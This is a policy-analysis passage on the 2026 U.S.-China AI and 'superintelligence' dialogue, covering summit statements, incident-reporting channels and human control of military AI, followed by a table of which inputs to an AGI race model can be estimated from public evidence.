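On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting SI incidents. The next day the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. Apart from the names, the two statements are nearly the same. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term super intelligence, but the Chinese statement did not use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.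 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the American side promised another meeting by November. The Chinese side promised one in November.

The difference in names is probably harmless if both governments know that SI is the American word for AI. If some Chinese officials take "SI" literally, they will think the Americans at the talks are claiming to lead in machines far beyond human ability.

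On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what he wanted from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, human control of the technology, and a direct line for serious incidents. Bessent also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree which were serious enough to pass on.

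The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to the financial news site BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. He also told other leaders at the summit that the United States would oppose any global regulation that might hold the technology back.

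Bessent added the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites both Bessent and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which quoted Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua again wrote "AI" where Bessent said "SI". The next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

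The talks address the real danger that one side might mistake an AI accident for an attack. A race between sceptics would start from a different mistake, about whether the other side expects a decisive advantage from AGI. Neither government has publicly offered to tell the other how likely it thinks AGI is, or what it would count as a crash programme. The talks could still lead to such exchanges, and they give officials a chance to ask what the other side means by superintelligence. If both governments are sceptical, a joint statement of their doubts would be a first step towards the common knowledge they need to avoid a race.

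### What can be estimated

The public evidence is much better for some inputs of the models than for others:

| Input | Evidence | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of racing (c) | Company accounts, state budgets, chip prices | Roughly, apart from the political cost |
| Other losses from a rival's programme (s) | Existing cyberweapons, drones and trade | Partly |
| Own probability of the prize (q) | Official texts, chip policy, speeches | Only as a wide range |
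| Value of winning (W) and loss from coming second (L) | Arguments about what AGI would do | No |
| Chance that the rival races (p) | Data centres, chip purchases | For large programmes already under way |
| Spread of types the rival might be | Disagreements among its officials | Hardly at all |
| Third-order beliefs | Scattered remarks | No |

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts the chance at about 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He explains his reasons carefully, but the estimate is one researcher's judgement about what Chinese leaders will come to think, and he expects their awareness to grow.

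Better evidence about q would still leave Beijing's race threshold very uncertain. If a spy established that Beijing's estimate lay between 1 and 3 per cent, the threshold could be anywhere from 60 per cent down to 9 per cent with the stakes in the main example. Those stakes are also invented, and analysts who disagree about whether a decisive prize exists will not agree on its size.

Changes in behaviour are easier to see than beliefs. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sudden concentration of chips and money in a few places and a change of tone in official statements. If Beijing also stopped limiting imports of advanced American chips, that would strongly suggest it had become less willing to wait. A similar change would be harder to spot in Washington, because American companies have already concentrated the chips and money.
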